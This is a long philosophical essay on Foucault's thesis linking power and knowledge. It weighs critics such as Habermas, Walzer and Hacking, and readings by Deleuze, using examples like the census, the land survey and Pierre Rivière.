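In *Punishment, Power, and History* (2004), the Dutch historian of crime Pieter Spierenburg argues that the evidence does not fit Foucault's account of an abrupt and total change in punishment between 1760 and 1840. He finds a long change that began around 1600, and says that several features of Foucault's modern system became visible only after 1840.

Foucault's own dates for the Hôtel-Dieu, where the daily visit preceded the resident physician by 110 years, fit this slower pace quite well. The examination still works as an example, because the cycle of testing, recording and treatment operates the same way however slowly people adopted it. But the gradual change weakens his larger story, in which a new kind of power and the sciences of man appeared at the same moment, because that timing is part of his case for connecting them.

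Spierenburg also prefers the sociologist Norbert Elias's account of power as a two-sided feature of every relationship. Spierenburg thinks Foucault often depicts power as an outside force to which people have to adapt. This fairly describes much of *Discipline and Punish*, where prisoners and pupils seldom do anything to the people in charge of them, although Foucault's later definition of power meets the objection. Spierenburg nevertheless values the connection Foucault drew between power and knowledge. He adds that some historians of prisons attributed views to Foucault that are not in the book.

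David Garland, a sociologist of punishment, makes a narrower criticism in *Criminological Knowledge and its Relation to Power* (1995). He accepts that criminological knowledge and power are intertwined but says that Foucault does not adequately depict the character and range of criminology, especially in the twentieth century. For example, a criminologist who studies whether street lighting reduces burglary needs neither a prisoner's biography nor a theory of the criminal type. Foucault could answer that he was explaining how criminology became possible, and that a field can outgrow its origins. But he could not then use those origins to describe what criminologists do now.

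In *Frameworks of Inquiry in the Sociology of Punishment*, Garland says that *Discipline and Punish* offers a way of theorizing about punishment rather than a theory of it. This is probably the best defence of the book. A historian can use this approach to look for records, norms and techniques of control without denying that punishment also expresses anger or religious belief. The method finds power wherever it is applied, but that does not show that nothing else was going on.

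### How people respond to being classified

The philosopher Ian Hacking identified another way experts can change the people they study. In "The Looping Effects of Human Kinds" (1995), he described how people may alter their behaviour or their idea of themselves in response to a classification. Experts then find that the old description no longer fits, and revise it. Hacking later called such classifications *interactive kinds*, in contrast to *indifferent kinds* such as quarks, which physicists do not change by naming them.

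Hacking's best-known example is multiple personality in North America. Earlier patients had typically shown two or three personalities. As the diagnosis spread from the 1970s, therapists began to look for more, and patients learned from therapists, books and television what the condition was like. By the 1980s many patients had a dozen or more, and clinicians had changed their understanding of the disorder. He thought that the patients had found a new way to be unhappy, and that they were really suffering rather than pretending.

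In the imaginary school, the teacher's description of the boy was simply right or wrong. Looping complicates this, because a boy who hears every week that he is a bad writer may stop trying. The teacher's judgement might be false when he first writes it down and true a year later. A researcher who began studying the boy in the second year would then wrongly conclude that the teacher had been right all along.

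Foucault comes close to this idea in a January 1984 interview, reprinted in *Ethics*. He says that doctors observed the major phenomena of hysteria precisely where they used the most coercion to make people take on the role of the mad. He did not think this made the patients unfree, since they formed this identity in relation to, and against, the person who declared them mad. This suggests that the symptoms were partly a response to the doctors.

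Looping and power-knowledge can each occur without the other. Someone who reads a magazine article about introverts and starts to refuse invitations has changed in response to a classification, with hardly any power relation involved. A surgeon who examines, records and treats a broken leg exercises some power over the patient, but the bone does not change in response to its diagnosis. A rise in diagnoses is weak evidence of looping, since doctors may only have become better at noticing the condition. Stronger evidence would be that the symptoms changed after the label became known, and changed most among people who had heard of it.

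### Psychiatry, medicine and physics

Foucault chose his cases partly because they were easy. In the interview *Truth and Power*, he recalls that he had wanted to study the political status of science, but thought it would be too complicated to ask how theoretical physics or organic chemistry related to a society's politics and economy. Psychiatry had a low "epistemological profile", meaning weak scientific standing, and obvious ties to institutions and social regulation. He expected to see the effects of power and knowledge more clearly there.

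Foucault sensibly began with a field whose ties to power are conspicuous, but a field chosen for that reason can't show that all fields have such ties. His remarks about physics leave open whether its ties to power are weaker or only harder to trace.

Medicine lies between the two. Foucault says it has a much more solid scientific structure than psychiatry but insists that it is also deeply involved in society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that *The Birth of the Clinic* (1963), his history of modern medicine, is less critical than his history of madness, and suggests that this is because medicine, unlike psychiatry, has a substantial core of objective truth.

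That contrast concerns how much criticism a science deserves, but medicine still involves power relations. At the Hôtel-Dieu, the process that taught doctors to recognize diseases also gave them authority over nurses and patients. If what they learned was true, then people can form true knowledge by exercising power. Medicine is therefore a useful test of the assumption that finding power behind a belief must discredit it.

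In *Panopticism* Foucault also distinguishes the sciences by their history. He traces the human sciences to the examination and the natural sciences to the medieval investigation, in which the Church and the growing states claimed the right to establish facts by questioning people and collecting reports. He argues that the investigation later broke away from its political model, when naturalists adopted it for the "calm knowledge of the animals, the plants or the earth", but that the examination has stayed close to disciplinary power, even in psychological tests and interviews.

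Foucault offers this as a broad sketch, using "perhaps" several times, and his derivation of natural science from the Inquisition is speculative. But the sketch is important evidence about the scope of his own thesis. If one way of gaining knowledge could detach itself from the power relations in which it began, then showing that a kind of knowledge began in power relations does not prove that it still depends on them.

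### Disciplined laboratories

Joseph Rouse, an American philosopher of science, argued for a wider application in *Knowledge and Power* (1987). He compared laboratories with Foucault's disciplinary institutions. Scientists build a small, simplified world and shut out whatever might interfere. They act on the things inside and track what happens. To use their results elsewhere, people often have to make the outside world more like the laboratory, with standard measures, purified materials and trained staff. A clinic that adopts a new blood test, for instance, may have to change when nurses draw blood, how they label it and how quickly they chill it.

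Foucault's 1982 definition makes it difficult to compare an enzyme to a prisoner, because it treats control over things as capacity and defines power as acting on people's conduct. Rouse's case is therefore strongest when it concerns the people around the enzyme. Reliable results depend on rules about who may enter the room and how they handle samples, and the results can lead to new rules for people who have never seen the laboratory. Experimental science commonly depends on such rules, and philosophers who consider only theories and evidence will probably miss this.

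But this dependence shapes what scientists find less than the corresponding dependence does in a prison. A strict laboratory and a relaxed one should measure the same boiling point if both work carefully. A strict prison, however, may produce different prisoners from a relaxed one, so the doctors in each could disagree even if both described what they saw correctly.

Physics can also give scientists a political importance that has nothing to do with studying people. In *Truth and Power*, Foucault mentions J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Foucault says the authorities hounded such scientists for their knowledge rather than for any general political message. The example shows how power can form around a natural science, but not whether it forms around every result in physics.

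### A number theorist and a birdwatcher

The claim that no knowledge exists without presupposing and constituting power relations has to cover people who work alone, such as the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. After failing his college examinations, he filled notebooks with mathematical results, many of them new and correct, before he wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy in 1913. This knowledge formed outside the examination. Even so, he had learned much of his mathematics from a book by George Carr, a tutor who coached students for examinations. In that sense, Ramanujan's work did presuppose an institution with power over its students.

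The other half of the claim is harder to defend. A correct theorem in a notebook that nobody else has read does not affect anyone's conduct, so it is unclear what power relation it could constitute. The theorem could be useful to someone later, perhaps in making codes, but almost anything might someday help someone influence other people. A claim about what *might* happen is also much weaker than the one Foucault made.

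A better answer is that Foucault meant *savoir*, the organized field, rather than a single item of *connaissance*. Number theory has teachers, journals and appointments, and some mathematicians have more say in which problems deserve attention. In the interview in *Ethics*, Foucault links mathematics to power through its teaching and the closed circle in which mathematicians reach a consensus. He adds that this link is totally different from the one in psychiatry, and that in some cases one could write the entire history of mathematics without mentioning it. The universal claim can still hold in this form, but it is much weaker, because the power relations around the field may not explain any of its theorems.

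Suppose a woman notes the date the first swallow reaches her village each spring. After twenty years she can calculate an average and say whether this year's birds are early. She has carried out much of an examination by observing, recording, comparing and finding a norm. But no treatment follows. She does nothing to make late swallows arrive sooner, and calling them late does not change their habits.

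Foucault compares the Panopticon with the royal menagerie at Versailles, where the king could look from a central room into cages of different species. He says that Bentham's building also does the work of a naturalist. The comparison fits caged animals under a keeper's control much better than it fits wild swallows. It also shows that observation and classification can look alike even when the relations of power are very different.

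The birdwatcher does owe something to institutions. Professional naturalists probably named her birds and wrote her field guide, and some of them may have worked for museums that depended on empires. Her notebook could also have political effects if she sent it to a conservation agency that then stopped a farmer from draining a pond. But until something like this happens, knowing when the swallows arrive gives her no power over anyone. Counting her private records as a power relation in themselves would make the thesis trivial.

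### The scope that the evidence supports

The thesis could apply to all knowledge, to all institutional science, or only to the sciences of human beings. Number theorists and birdwatchers are strong counterexamples to the broadest version, because their knowledge need not create any new power relation, even if they depend on institutions for their training.

A weaker version of the thesis is plausible for institutional science. The managers, funders and rules of laboratories and universities affect which questions scientists pursue and who can answer them. Rouse gives good reason to think that controlling people is often part of producing reliable results. But this evidence does not show that every result creates new power over people, or that power and knowledge are equally connected in every science, so a historian would have to trace the connection in each case.

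Foucault's evidence supports the third scope best. Teachers, doctors and prison officials gained knowledge of people by having authority over them, and used that knowledge to govern them more closely. Even within that scope, "no knowledge" goes too far. A psychologist may learn something about human vision by having volunteers compare shades of blue, although she has little authority over them and nobody uses the result to manage them. The claim is much stronger for a prison psychologist whose report affects when an inmate goes free. The inmate has a reason to behave differently in the interview, and the psychologist's next report may depend on how he responds to the first.

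## The identity reading: power and knowledge as one thing

When a prison psychologist reports on an inmate, learning about the man and affecting how long he stays in prison can look like a single act. Readers who conclude from this that knowledge simply is power often confuse three claims: that power and knowledge are identical, that knowledge is only an effect of power, and that the two always occur together. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others, and the well-known objection that Foucault's thesis refutes itself does not work against all three.

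### Identity, reduction and coextension

If power and knowledge are strictly identical, the two words name one thing, as "the morning star" and "the evening star" both name Venus, and whatever is true of one is true of the other. But the psychologist's report can be accurate or inaccurate, and it makes no sense to describe the authority to delay a man's release in those terms. The inmate can also resist that authority by refusing the interview, whereas he has no way to resist the fact that he is left-handed. One such difference refutes strict identity, which is probably why Foucault's more careful critics seldom attribute it to him.

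Reduction is the claim that knowledge is nothing but an effect of power. It does not also reduce power to knowledge. On this view, once we know who had power over the inmate and whose purposes the report served, there is no further question about whether the report is right.

Calling something an effect of power is a much weaker claim than calling it *nothing but* an effect of power. A portrait is an effect of the sitter's wealth, because somebody had to pay the painter, but it can still be a good or a bad likeness. Calling it nothing but an effect of wealth implies that the sitter's face had no influence on the face in the painting.

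Coextension is the claim that wherever there is power there is knowledge, and vice versa. Even if Foucault had proved this, he would not have shown that power and knowledge are one thing. Equal sides and equal angles always go together in a triangle, but they are still different properties. A rhombus, for example, can have equal sides and unequal angles.

If power and knowledge were identical, they would indeed always occur together, so the number theorist and the birdwatcher, who know things without gaining power over anyone, are also counterexamples to identity. Reduction is slightly harder to refute by counterexample, because it rules out only knowledge without power and allows power without knowledge, such as a mugger's threat to a stranger.

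In *Discipline and Punish*, Foucault claims that neither power nor knowledge exists without the other. This implies that they are coextensive and that there is some kind of dependence between them, but it doesn't imply that they are identical.

### The texts in its favour

The best evidence for the identity reading comes from *Truth and Power*, where Foucault says that truth is neither outside power nor lacking in it, and that people produce it only through many forms of constraint. Trying to free truth from every system of power, he says, would be a chimera, "for truth is already power". These remarks come from his written answer to the interviewers' last question, so they were not a slip of the tongue.

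Earlier in the interview, Foucault says he distrusts the concept of ideology, partly because people always contrast it with something that is supposed to count as truth. He would rather study how "effects of truth" arise within discourses that are in themselves neither true nor false. A reader could naturally take this to mean that there are only effects, and no truth behind them.

In *Discipline and Punish*, Foucault remarks that the examination makes the "superimposition" of power relations and knowledge relations especially visible. This similarly hints at identity, but two things can be superimposed and remain distinct, so the remark fits coextension at least as well.

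The sentence about truth and power also looks different in context. Foucault goes on to say that the task is to detach the power of truth from the social, economic and cultural forms of hegemony in which it now operates. If truth and power were the same thing, "the power of truth" would mean the power of power, and it is hard to see what anyone would be detaching. In the same answer he describes truth as "in a circular relation" with the systems of power that produce and sustain it, and with the effects of power that it brings about. Such a relation involves at least two different things. Medical licensing might be an example. The state gives doctors the sole right to certify illness, their certificates determine who may stay off work, and because the certificates matter, the state has a reason to regulate doctors more closely.

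Foucault uses "truth" to mean the rules by which people separate the true from the false and attach particular effects of power to the true, not the truths they discover and accept. Courts, for instance, may let only a qualified psychiatrist testify about a defendant's sanity. That rule gives psychiatrists power over defendants before any of them testifies, and it would do so even if every psychiatrist who testified was right. On this definition, "truth is already power" means roughly that a society's rules for deciding what counts as true already give some people power over others.

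Foucault supports this interpretation elsewhere in the interview, when he says that the rules of a science determine which propositions are scientifically acceptable, and *hence* capable of being verified or falsified. If being acceptable were the same as being true, there would be nothing left to verify. But he is partly to blame for being misunderstood, because most readers won't expect "truth" to mean a set of rules, and he could have used "regime of truth", a better phrase that appears on the same pages. He also called his own propositions about truth suggestions for further testing rather than firm assertions.

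Foucault's 1971 essay "Nietzsche, Genealogy, History" is harder to explain away. Genealogy, a term he borrowed from Nietzsche, is history that explains how fields of knowledge and their objects came into being. Foucault writes that a historical study of the will to knowledge reveals that "all knowledge rests upon injustice", and that not even the act of knowing gives anyone a right to truth. He is explaining Nietzsche's views and does not say how far he agrees, but he does not disagree either. The essay also predates his main account of power as productive. A reader may fairly conclude that it reduces knowledge to power, but not that it makes them identical, since a thing cannot rest upon itself.

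### What the critics attribute to him

Jürgen Habermas is the most important source for the view that Foucault reduced knowledge to power. In *The Genealogical Writing of History* (1986; German original 1984), Habermas accuses Foucault of three reductions. He says that Foucault explains people's discourse from outside instead of understanding what they mean, that he reduces "ought" to "is", and that in his work validity claims are "functionally reduced to effects of power". A validity claim is a speaker's claim, usually unstated, that what they say is true or right.

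Habermas takes one of his examples, the end of gladiatorial contests in late Rome, from the historian Paul Veyne. A traditional historian might explain it by the humanizing influence of Christianity. A genealogist would say that one form of power had replaced another, and that rulers who had treated the people as a flock of sheep now treated them as children in need of education. On this account, the arguments Romans gave against the games would merely express a practice of domination that the Romans themselves did not recognize. Habermas objects that this leaves out whether any of the arguments were good.

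Habermas also says that in Foucault's account the discourses of the human sciences "fuse" with the practices that apply them. A fusion of power and knowledge need not make them identical, though the word can suggest it. Copper and tin fuse to make bronze, and a metallurgist can still measure how much of each it contains. Habermas objects to the fusion on practical grounds. If the human sciences and their uses form a single opaque complex, critics cannot attack the practice by exposing the false beliefs behind it, because the practice no longer depends on beliefs.

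The American political theorist Michael Walzer attributes to Foucault a two-way relation between power and knowledge, not an identity. In *The Politics of Michel Foucault*, a lecture from 1982, he jokes that Foucault sometimes seems committed to little more than an elaborate pun on "discipline", which means both a branch of knowledge and a system of control. But he goes on to say that prisoners could not be studied if there were no prisons, and that penology in turn supplies the prison system with its rationale. He even says that on Foucault's view knowledge "isn't merely ideological but also true", which a reductionist could not accept.

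Walzer objects to the relativism he sees in Foucault. He says Foucault believes that truth is "relative to its sanctions", so each society has its own truths and its own means of enforcing them, and nobody has an independent standpoint from which to criticize any of them. A person could hold this view without thinking that knowledge and power are the same thing.

In *Foucault's Ethics of Power*, Wolf attributes a common complaint to Habermas, Walzer and Charles Taylor, that Foucault makes truth a function of power and so has no truth outside power on which to base his criticism. The word "function" obscures the differences between the three critics. The boiling point of water is a function of air pressure, but it is not air pressure, and a climber can measure it correctly halfway up a mountain. A critic who objects that Foucault makes truth a function of power has to say what kind of function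 it is.

The British philosopher Miranda Fricker raises the worry about reduction in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). The book is about the wrongs people suffer as knowers, for example when listeners believe them less because of prejudice. Fricker criticizes postmodernism in general. She argues that if reason is only an operation of power, we can't distinguish what we have reason to think from what power is doing to our thinking. She needs that distinction because a jury that disbelieves a witness out of prejudice wrongs the witness only if the testimony deserved more belief than the jury gave it.

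In her chapter in the handbook by Kidd and colleagues, Amy Allen accepts the worry but denies that it applies to Foucault. She thinks he shares Fricker's interest in how reason and social power become entangled, and points to his description of his own project as a "rational critique of rationality". Someone who thought that reason was only power would have no grounds for calling the critique rational.

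### Foucault's denials

Foucault rejected the identity reading outright in a 1983 interview with Gérard Raulet, a French scholar of German philosophy. He said he laughed when he saw people attribute to him the thesis that knowledge is power, or that power is knowledge, because the relation between them was exactly what he was trying to study. "If they were identical, I would not have to study them," he said.

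This shows clearly what Foucault thought he was doing, but it is not quite sound as an argument. A person can study how two things are related and discover that they are the same, as astronomers could when they learned that the morning star and the evening star were one planet. So Foucault's asking the question proves that he did not *assume* power and knowledge were identical, but only his histories could show that they really are different.

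Foucault was also denying that knowledge and power are identical, rather than that knowledge can be reduced to power. Someone who believed that knowledge was only an effect of power could still study the relation between them by asking how power produced knowledge. Habermas could therefore accept everything Foucault said to Raulet and keep his objection.

Thomas Keenan quotes the denial in "The 'Paradox' of Knowledge and Power" (1987), an essay on how to read Foucault's pairing of the two terms. The inverted commas around "paradox" are apt. As the triangles show, it is not contradictory to say that power and knowledge are both inseparable and different, though it can seem so.

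Foucault had taken the same position in print seven years before the interview. In *The History of Sexuality* (p. 98 of the English edition), he says that techniques of knowledge and strategies of power are not external to each other, even though they have "specific roles" and are "linked together on the basis of their difference". He then proposes to start from "local centres" of power-knowledge, such as the relation between a penitent and a confessor, where the roles are easy to tell apart. The confessor asks questions to learn what the penitent has done and desired, and uses his authority to impose a penance, which changes what the penitent does next. If asking and directing were the same activity, neither could add anything to the other.

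The 1976 passage is better evidence than the interview because Foucault wrote it before Habermas and Walzer published these criticisms, so it can't be a retreat under pressure from them. It also agrees with his 1973 lecture, where he said that power and *savoir* were not bound together in the mode of identity. Together with the interview, these statements cover the ten years in which he did most of his work on the subject, and they show that he did not think power and knowledge were strictly identical.

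They are weaker evidence against reduction, because techniques of knowledge could have a role of their own and still never lead to anything true. Foucault's description of scientific propositions as open to verification is better evidence, as is his view that medicine has a more solid scientific structure than psychiatry. He could not have drawn that contrast if each science could be described only by the power that produced it.

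### The self-refutation argument

The objection that Foucault's thesis refutes itself has three premises and a conclusion:

1. All knowledge is an effect of power.
2. Effects of power have no claim to truth.
3. Foucault offers his thesis as knowledge.
4. Therefore his thesis has no claim to truth.

The charge is that Foucault cannot consistently ask anyone to believe his thesis, because the thesis undermines his right to assert it. Philosophers call this a performative contradiction. Someone who says "I am not speaking" is in a similar position, since the sentence could be true of them at another moment but never while they are saying it. The charge leaves open whether Foucault's thesis is true, since even a lucky guess can be true when the guesser had no right to assert it.

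He also can't answer the objection by denying that his thesis is knowledge, because by his own admission it would then be only an opinion. If it is knowledge, it is an effect of power like all other knowledge. The objection therefore depends on whether effects of power really have no claim to truth.

This is plainly wrong as a general statement. Many governments require households to complete a census and can fine those that refuse. The resulting figures are a direct effect of power, and they are often more accurate than those from a voluntary survey, because the people who ignore voluntary surveys are not a random sample. Courts also compel witnesses to testify, and the witnesses often tell the truth.

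Power does destroy a claim to truth in some cases. Suppose interrogators torture a suspect until he confesses. If he would have confessed whether or not he was guilty, the confession gives us no reason to think he was guilty. The census is different because the count would have been lower if fewer people had lived in the country. A result's claim to truth depends on whether the result would have changed if the facts had been different, and power can make that more or less likely.

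The premise becomes plausible if we change it to "whatever is *nothing but* an effect of power has no claim to truth." Power would have produced such a statement whatever the facts were, as with the forced confession. But then we also have to change the opening premise to "all knowledge is nothing but an effect of power." Otherwise "effect of power" has two senses in the argument and the conclusion doesn't follow.

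The objection therefore has a problem on either reading of "effect of power". If the phrase means only that power helped to produce the knowledge, Foucault accepts the opening premise, or something close to it, but the premise about truth is false. If it means "nothing but an effect of power", the premise about truth is reasonable, but the opening premise is a reduction that he did not state in his main accounts of power-knowledge. Showing that knowledge depends on power, or that the two are coextensive, is not enough to make the argument work.

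Habermas's own version is subtler because it concerns what knowledge does more than where it comes from. He reads Foucault as saying that the whole meaning of a truth claim is its contribution to the self-assertion of the discourse it belongs to. The meaning of "Prisons make offenders worse" would then be just the sentence's influence on readers and officials. Foucault's histories could succeed only by gaining followers, and Habermas says that exposing the human sciences would then be pointless.

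This result would be devastating, but it also depends on reduction. A statement can influence people and still be true. A newspaper's report that a bridge is unsafe may force a minister to resign, and engineers can still inspect the bridge to see whether the report is right. Foucault does say that true discourses have effects of power, but Habermas's argument needs the further claim that they have no other content. His best evidence for that claim is the Nietzsche essay, and he concedes that Foucault admits to such views only when interpreting Nietzsche. Habermas takes this as evasion, but it could equally be because the views were Nietzsche's.

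### Habermas without the reduction

Part of Habermas's criticism still has force if Foucault believed only that knowledge depends on power. In his 1976 lectures, Foucault said that genealogists should recover "subjugated knowledges", meaning what patients, nurses, prisoners and guards knew about institutions and what scholars had dismissed as naive. Habermas compares this with the early work of the Marxist philosopher Georg Lukács, who thought that workers could see capitalist society more truly because of their place in it. Lukács supported this with a philosophy of history in which the workers' interest was also the general interest, but Foucault had no such philosophy. Habermas argues that, on Foucault's account, the people who overthrow today's hierarchy of knowledge will only set up another, and their discourse will count "neither more nor less" than the one it replaced.

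Critics who win may well become the new authorities, but their claims can still be better than the old ones. A prisoner may know more than the governor about what happens on the landing at night because he is there. He may also be lying or mistaken, and other witnesses or the prison's records can sometimes show whether he is. Foucault relied on this kind of evidence in his histories, and historians such as Spierenburg have criticized him for getting it wrong. Such a dispute would be impossible if all discourses counted equally.

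But Foucault never explained in general terms when power helps people to find things out and when it misleads them. He describes each society's regime of truth without saying how one could be better than another at reaching the truth. Anyone who accepts that knowledge depends on power needs such an account, at least to explain why a census is more reliable than a forced confession. Habermas was right to notice this gap, but it is a much less serious fault than a contradiction would be.

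Habermas also objects that Foucault wrote about the past from the standpoint of the present. Foucault's periods always lead up to the disciplinary power of his own time. This can distort a history and may help explain why Foucault made the changes around 1800 look so abrupt. But it can't by itself make a history false, because an interest in the present affects which questions a historian asks, and the archives may still contain the answers.

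Habermas also asks, following Nancy Fraser, why anyone should resist power at all. Freyenhagen separates five concerns within the criticisms that Habermas, Fraser and Taylor made of Foucault's values, and none of them depends on reducing knowledge to power. A historian who thought that knowledge had nothing to do with power would still have to explain why domination is bad. These are fair questions to ask Foucault, but they are not reasons to reject the power-knowledge thesis in particular.

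In *On possibilising genealogy*, Lorenzini (2022) replies that the critics see genealogy only as a way of unmasking things or calling them into question. He argues that it also has a "possibilising" dimension, which gives it a normative force of its own. A history can encourage people by showing them that they could live differently. But an alternative can be cruel, so people who learn that one exists still need a reason to prefer it.

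Walzer gives a better reason for keeping power and knowledge apart. He agrees that the accepted truths of law, medicine and psychiatry are implicated in the exercise of power, but points out that they also regulate it. The truths of psychiatry, for example, distinguish confining the mad from confining political dissidents. In the later decades of the Soviet Union, psychiatrists confined dissidents, often with a diagnosis of "sluggish schizophrenia". If knowledge were only an effect of power, a foreign psychiatrist who examined one of these people and found no illness would only have been taking the side of a rival power. The psychiatrist depended on a profession, a training and a licence, all of which involve power relations, but could still have been right that the patient was sane.

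## The mutual-conditioning reading: two things that need each other

Readers who accept that power and knowledge are distinct still have to explain how they are related. In a May 1981 review of the collection *Power/Knowledge* for The New York Review of Books, Ian Hacking considered two short answers and called both bad. One is that knowledge is an instrument that people in power use for their own ends. The other is that a new body of knowledge creates a new class of people or institutions that can then exercise a new kind of power.

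The powerful use knowledge, as when governments hire chemists to make explosives. Knowledge also makes new people powerful. After Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, hospitals came to employ radiologists, whose opinion could decide whether a surgeon operated. The mutual-conditioning reading is appealing because it combines these two claims.

Hacking thinks Foucault was not looking for a relation between "two givens". If we join the short answers, we still start with a government that already has its power and a chemistry that already has its results, and then describe how each affects the other. We don't ask how that kind of power, or that kind of science, became possible.

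One of Hacking's examples is a murder case whose documents Foucault published in 1973. In 1835 Pierre Rivière, a young peasant in Normandy, killed his mother, sister and brother. One doctor found no sign of madness in him, while another believed he had been mad since childhood. The jury convicted him and the court sentenced him to death. Leading Paris psychiatrists then declared him insane, and the king reduced the sentence to life imprisonment. Hacking says Rivière's fate depended less on the facts about him than on the possibility of thinking of him in the experts' categories.

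The doctors' knowledge and the court's power depended on each other. French law excused the insane, so the court needed some idea of what insanity was before it could decide whom to punish. The doctors' opinions could help to save a man's life only because the law gave insanity that importance. "Fixed his fate" is a little strong, since experts using the same categories reached opposite conclusions about him, but the categories did determine what they were arguing about.

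### Causal and constitutive dependence

Power and knowledge could depend on each other causally, constitutively, or in both ways. A plant depends causally on rain that fell earlier, whereas a buyer depends constitutively on a seller, because buying something consists partly in somebody else's selling it, and neither act comes before the other.

A land survey illustrates causal dependence. In 1807 Napoleon's government ordered a survey of every plot in France to share out the land tax more evenly. The state's authority allowed surveyors to enter fields and question owners. They produced maps and registers, which tax officials could use against an owner who had been understating his land. Because the tax depended on who owned each plot, clerks then recorded changes of ownership, which gave later officials records to work from.

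We can write this as a loop in which each step takes time:

K(t+1) = F(P(t), K(t), W(t))

P(t+1) = G(P(t), K(t), E(t))

Here P(t) is the state of power relations at time *t*, K(t) is what officials know at that time, and W(t) is the part of the world they are studying, in this case the fields. Including W(t) means that knowledge is not only an effect of power, because a longer field normally produces a longer line on the map. E(t) is everything else that affects power, such as money, law and the farmers' willingness to cooperate. F and G stand for whatever processes turn the earlier state into the later one.

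Power and knowledge can depend on each other without vicious circularity, because each depends on an earlier state of the other. The tax office's new power depends on the register, which was made earlier and depended on the authority the surveyors already had. The circle would be vicious only if the office needed its new power to make the register that gave it that power. Biologists solve the chicken-and-egg puzzle in the same way, by tracing hens back to ancestors that were not quite hens.

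The loop also has to start somewhere. A ruler might begin with some soldiers and a rough guess about who is rich, which is power with very little knowledge. Causal dependence therefore supports only the claim that certain kinds of power grow by producing knowledge and then using it, which is weaker than Foucault's claim that *no* power relation exists without a field of knowledge.

Constitutive dependence comes closer to the universal claim. When a judge says "three years" at the end of a burglary trial, the defendant goes to prison, but the same words from somebody in the public gallery have no effect. The judge's words count as a sentence because the law defines burglary, conviction and the powers of the court. These categories are part of what the judge's authority consists of, not an earlier cause of it. In turn, a definition of burglary in a professor's draft code is only a proposal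 until some court has the authority to apply it.

One way to tell the two kinds of dependence apart is to imagine removing the knowledge. If a fire destroyed the land registers, the tax office would still have its staff and legal powers, and its power over landowners would weaken gradually as they began to understate their land again. If the legal categories disappeared, the judge's authority to sentence burglars would disappear at once. A judge who forgets the definition of burglary is still a judge, because the knowledge in question is *savoir*, the organized field, which lawyers keep in codes and case reports as well as in their heads. The judge's authority also does not depend on particular findings, such as whether this defendant broke this window.

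A complete causal history can also leave out the constitutive question. Hacking imagines tracing every step from an order signed by Stalin to one victim in the Gulag, the Soviet system of labour camps. This history would explain why that person suffered, but it would take for granted that such camps existed and that official categories, such as "enemy of the people", marked out whom to send there.

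Foucault uses both ideas without separating them. When he says power and knowledge came to reinforce each other in a circular process, as in the repeated examination of pupils and patients, he is describing causes that act over time. When he says knowledge presupposes and constitutes power relations "at the same time", he seems to mean something closer to the relation between the judge and the law. His histories are mostly evidence for causal loops. To establish the constitutive claim, he would also have to show what a doctor's or a warder's authority consisted of, and that it could not have existed without the field of knowledge.

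### Deleuze's version

The French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who had campaigned with Foucault for prisoners' rights, spent a year teaching a seminar on him after Foucault died in 1984. In the lecture of 25 February, Deleuze (1986, *Seminar on Foucault, 1985-1986*) held that power and knowledge differ in kind, that each presupposes the other, and that power nevertheless has primacy.

On this account, power consists of relations in which one force affects another that is capable of being affected. Knowledge consists of organized forms. Deleuze explains the contrast by describing discipline as imposing any task at all on any small group of people. This description leaves out who the people are and what the task is for. Specifying that they are children and that the task is to educate them brings in knowledge, because there is a body of knowledge about educating, just as there are others about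 punishing prisoners and putting workers to work.

Thirty people sit in rows, each with a set task, while someone walks between the rows and checks what they are doing. The room could be a classroom, a prison or a factory workshop. Deleuze uses "power" to mean roughly what these three rooms have in common, and "knowledge" to mean what makes one of them a classroom. He accepts that every such room is already a particular kind of institution. He says that experience only presents mixtures of power and knowledge, and that philosophers separate the two by abstraction, much as they might plot them on two axes of a graph.

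The contrast helps to explain how the same techniques could move from barracks to schools and hospitals, but it is less clear that it is a difference in *kind*. Deleuze may have described a single activity at two levels of generality, since "imposing a task on a small group" is more general than "educating children" but more specific than "affecting other people".

His claim that each presupposes the other is easier to accept. He says the forms of knowledge would be empty without relations of force, and that without those forms power would be fleeting and nobody could preserve or reproduce it. A syllabus, for example, has no effect on pupils if no teacher can get them to follow it. A supervisor who makes thirty people copy out a page affects them for an hour, but with a timetable, a syllabus and an agreed idea of what a pupil is, a different supervisor can do the same thing next year.

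To explain the primacy of power, Deleuze distinguishes several types of cause. An efficient cause goes outside itself to produce something separate, as the Christian God does in creating the world. An emanative cause stays as it is while producing something external to it, as a spider does in making its web. An immanent cause keeps its effect within itself, as God does with the world according to Spinoza. Deleuze says that power is an immanent cause of knowledge, but an unusual one, because it would remain merely "virtual" without knowledge. Relations of force have no stable existence until forms of knowledge actualize them.

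Forms of knowledge actualize relations of force in two ways. They *integrate* these relations by connecting and aligning them, as a mathematical curve passes near scattered special points but is distinct from them. They also *differentiate* the relations by developing them in separate directions, above all into what people can see and what they can say.

In his lecture of 7 January 1986, Deleuze illustrated the curve with the letters A, Z, E, R and T, which begin the top row of a French keyboard. Their order reflects how often letters occur in French, which ones tend to occur together and how the typist's fingers move. Deleuze treats these relations between letters and fingers as relations of force, and the sequence AZERT puts them into a fixed form. The example makes integration much clearer, but it also shows how far he has stretched "power". Foucault defined power in 1982 as action on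 what other people might do, so his definition does not apply to letters, which cannot act.

A student at the February lecture objected that Deleuze seemed to need a double causality, since knowledge that is an effect of power but also has autonomy looks like a second cause. Deleuze replied that power and knowledge are autonomous at one level, presuppose each other at another, and are cause and effect at a third, and that none of these points of view eliminates the others. When the student still saw a contradiction, Deleuze said he could not see one and that contradictions are never all that serious.

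He could have answered better by comparing power to a language, which exists only in what people say, write and understand, yet also shapes what they say next. So there is no contradiction in a cause that exists only in its effects. But the comparison does not show that power comes first, because speakers also change their language by using it. If Deleuze allows knowledge to act on power in a similar way, he needs another reason to say that power has primacy.

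### Whether power comes first

Other readers agree with Deleuze that power and knowledge are distinct and depend on each other, but do not give power the priority he does. Mark Kelly, in his Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, denies that either has causal priority. He finds the same restraint in Foucault's *History of Madness* (1961), which describes changes in ideas about reason and in the institutions that confined the mad without claiming that either caused the other.

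The philosopher Linda Alcoff is more concerned to protect knowledge. In *Foucault's normative epistemology*, Alcoff (2013) reads Foucault as always working with both terms and never letting power eclipse knowledge. On her reading, the two help to constitute each other, but an account of strategic manoeuvres cannot replace an analysis of knowledge itself. In the land survey example, somebody could explain exactly why the state wanted a map and still have to ask whether the surveyors' methods were any good.

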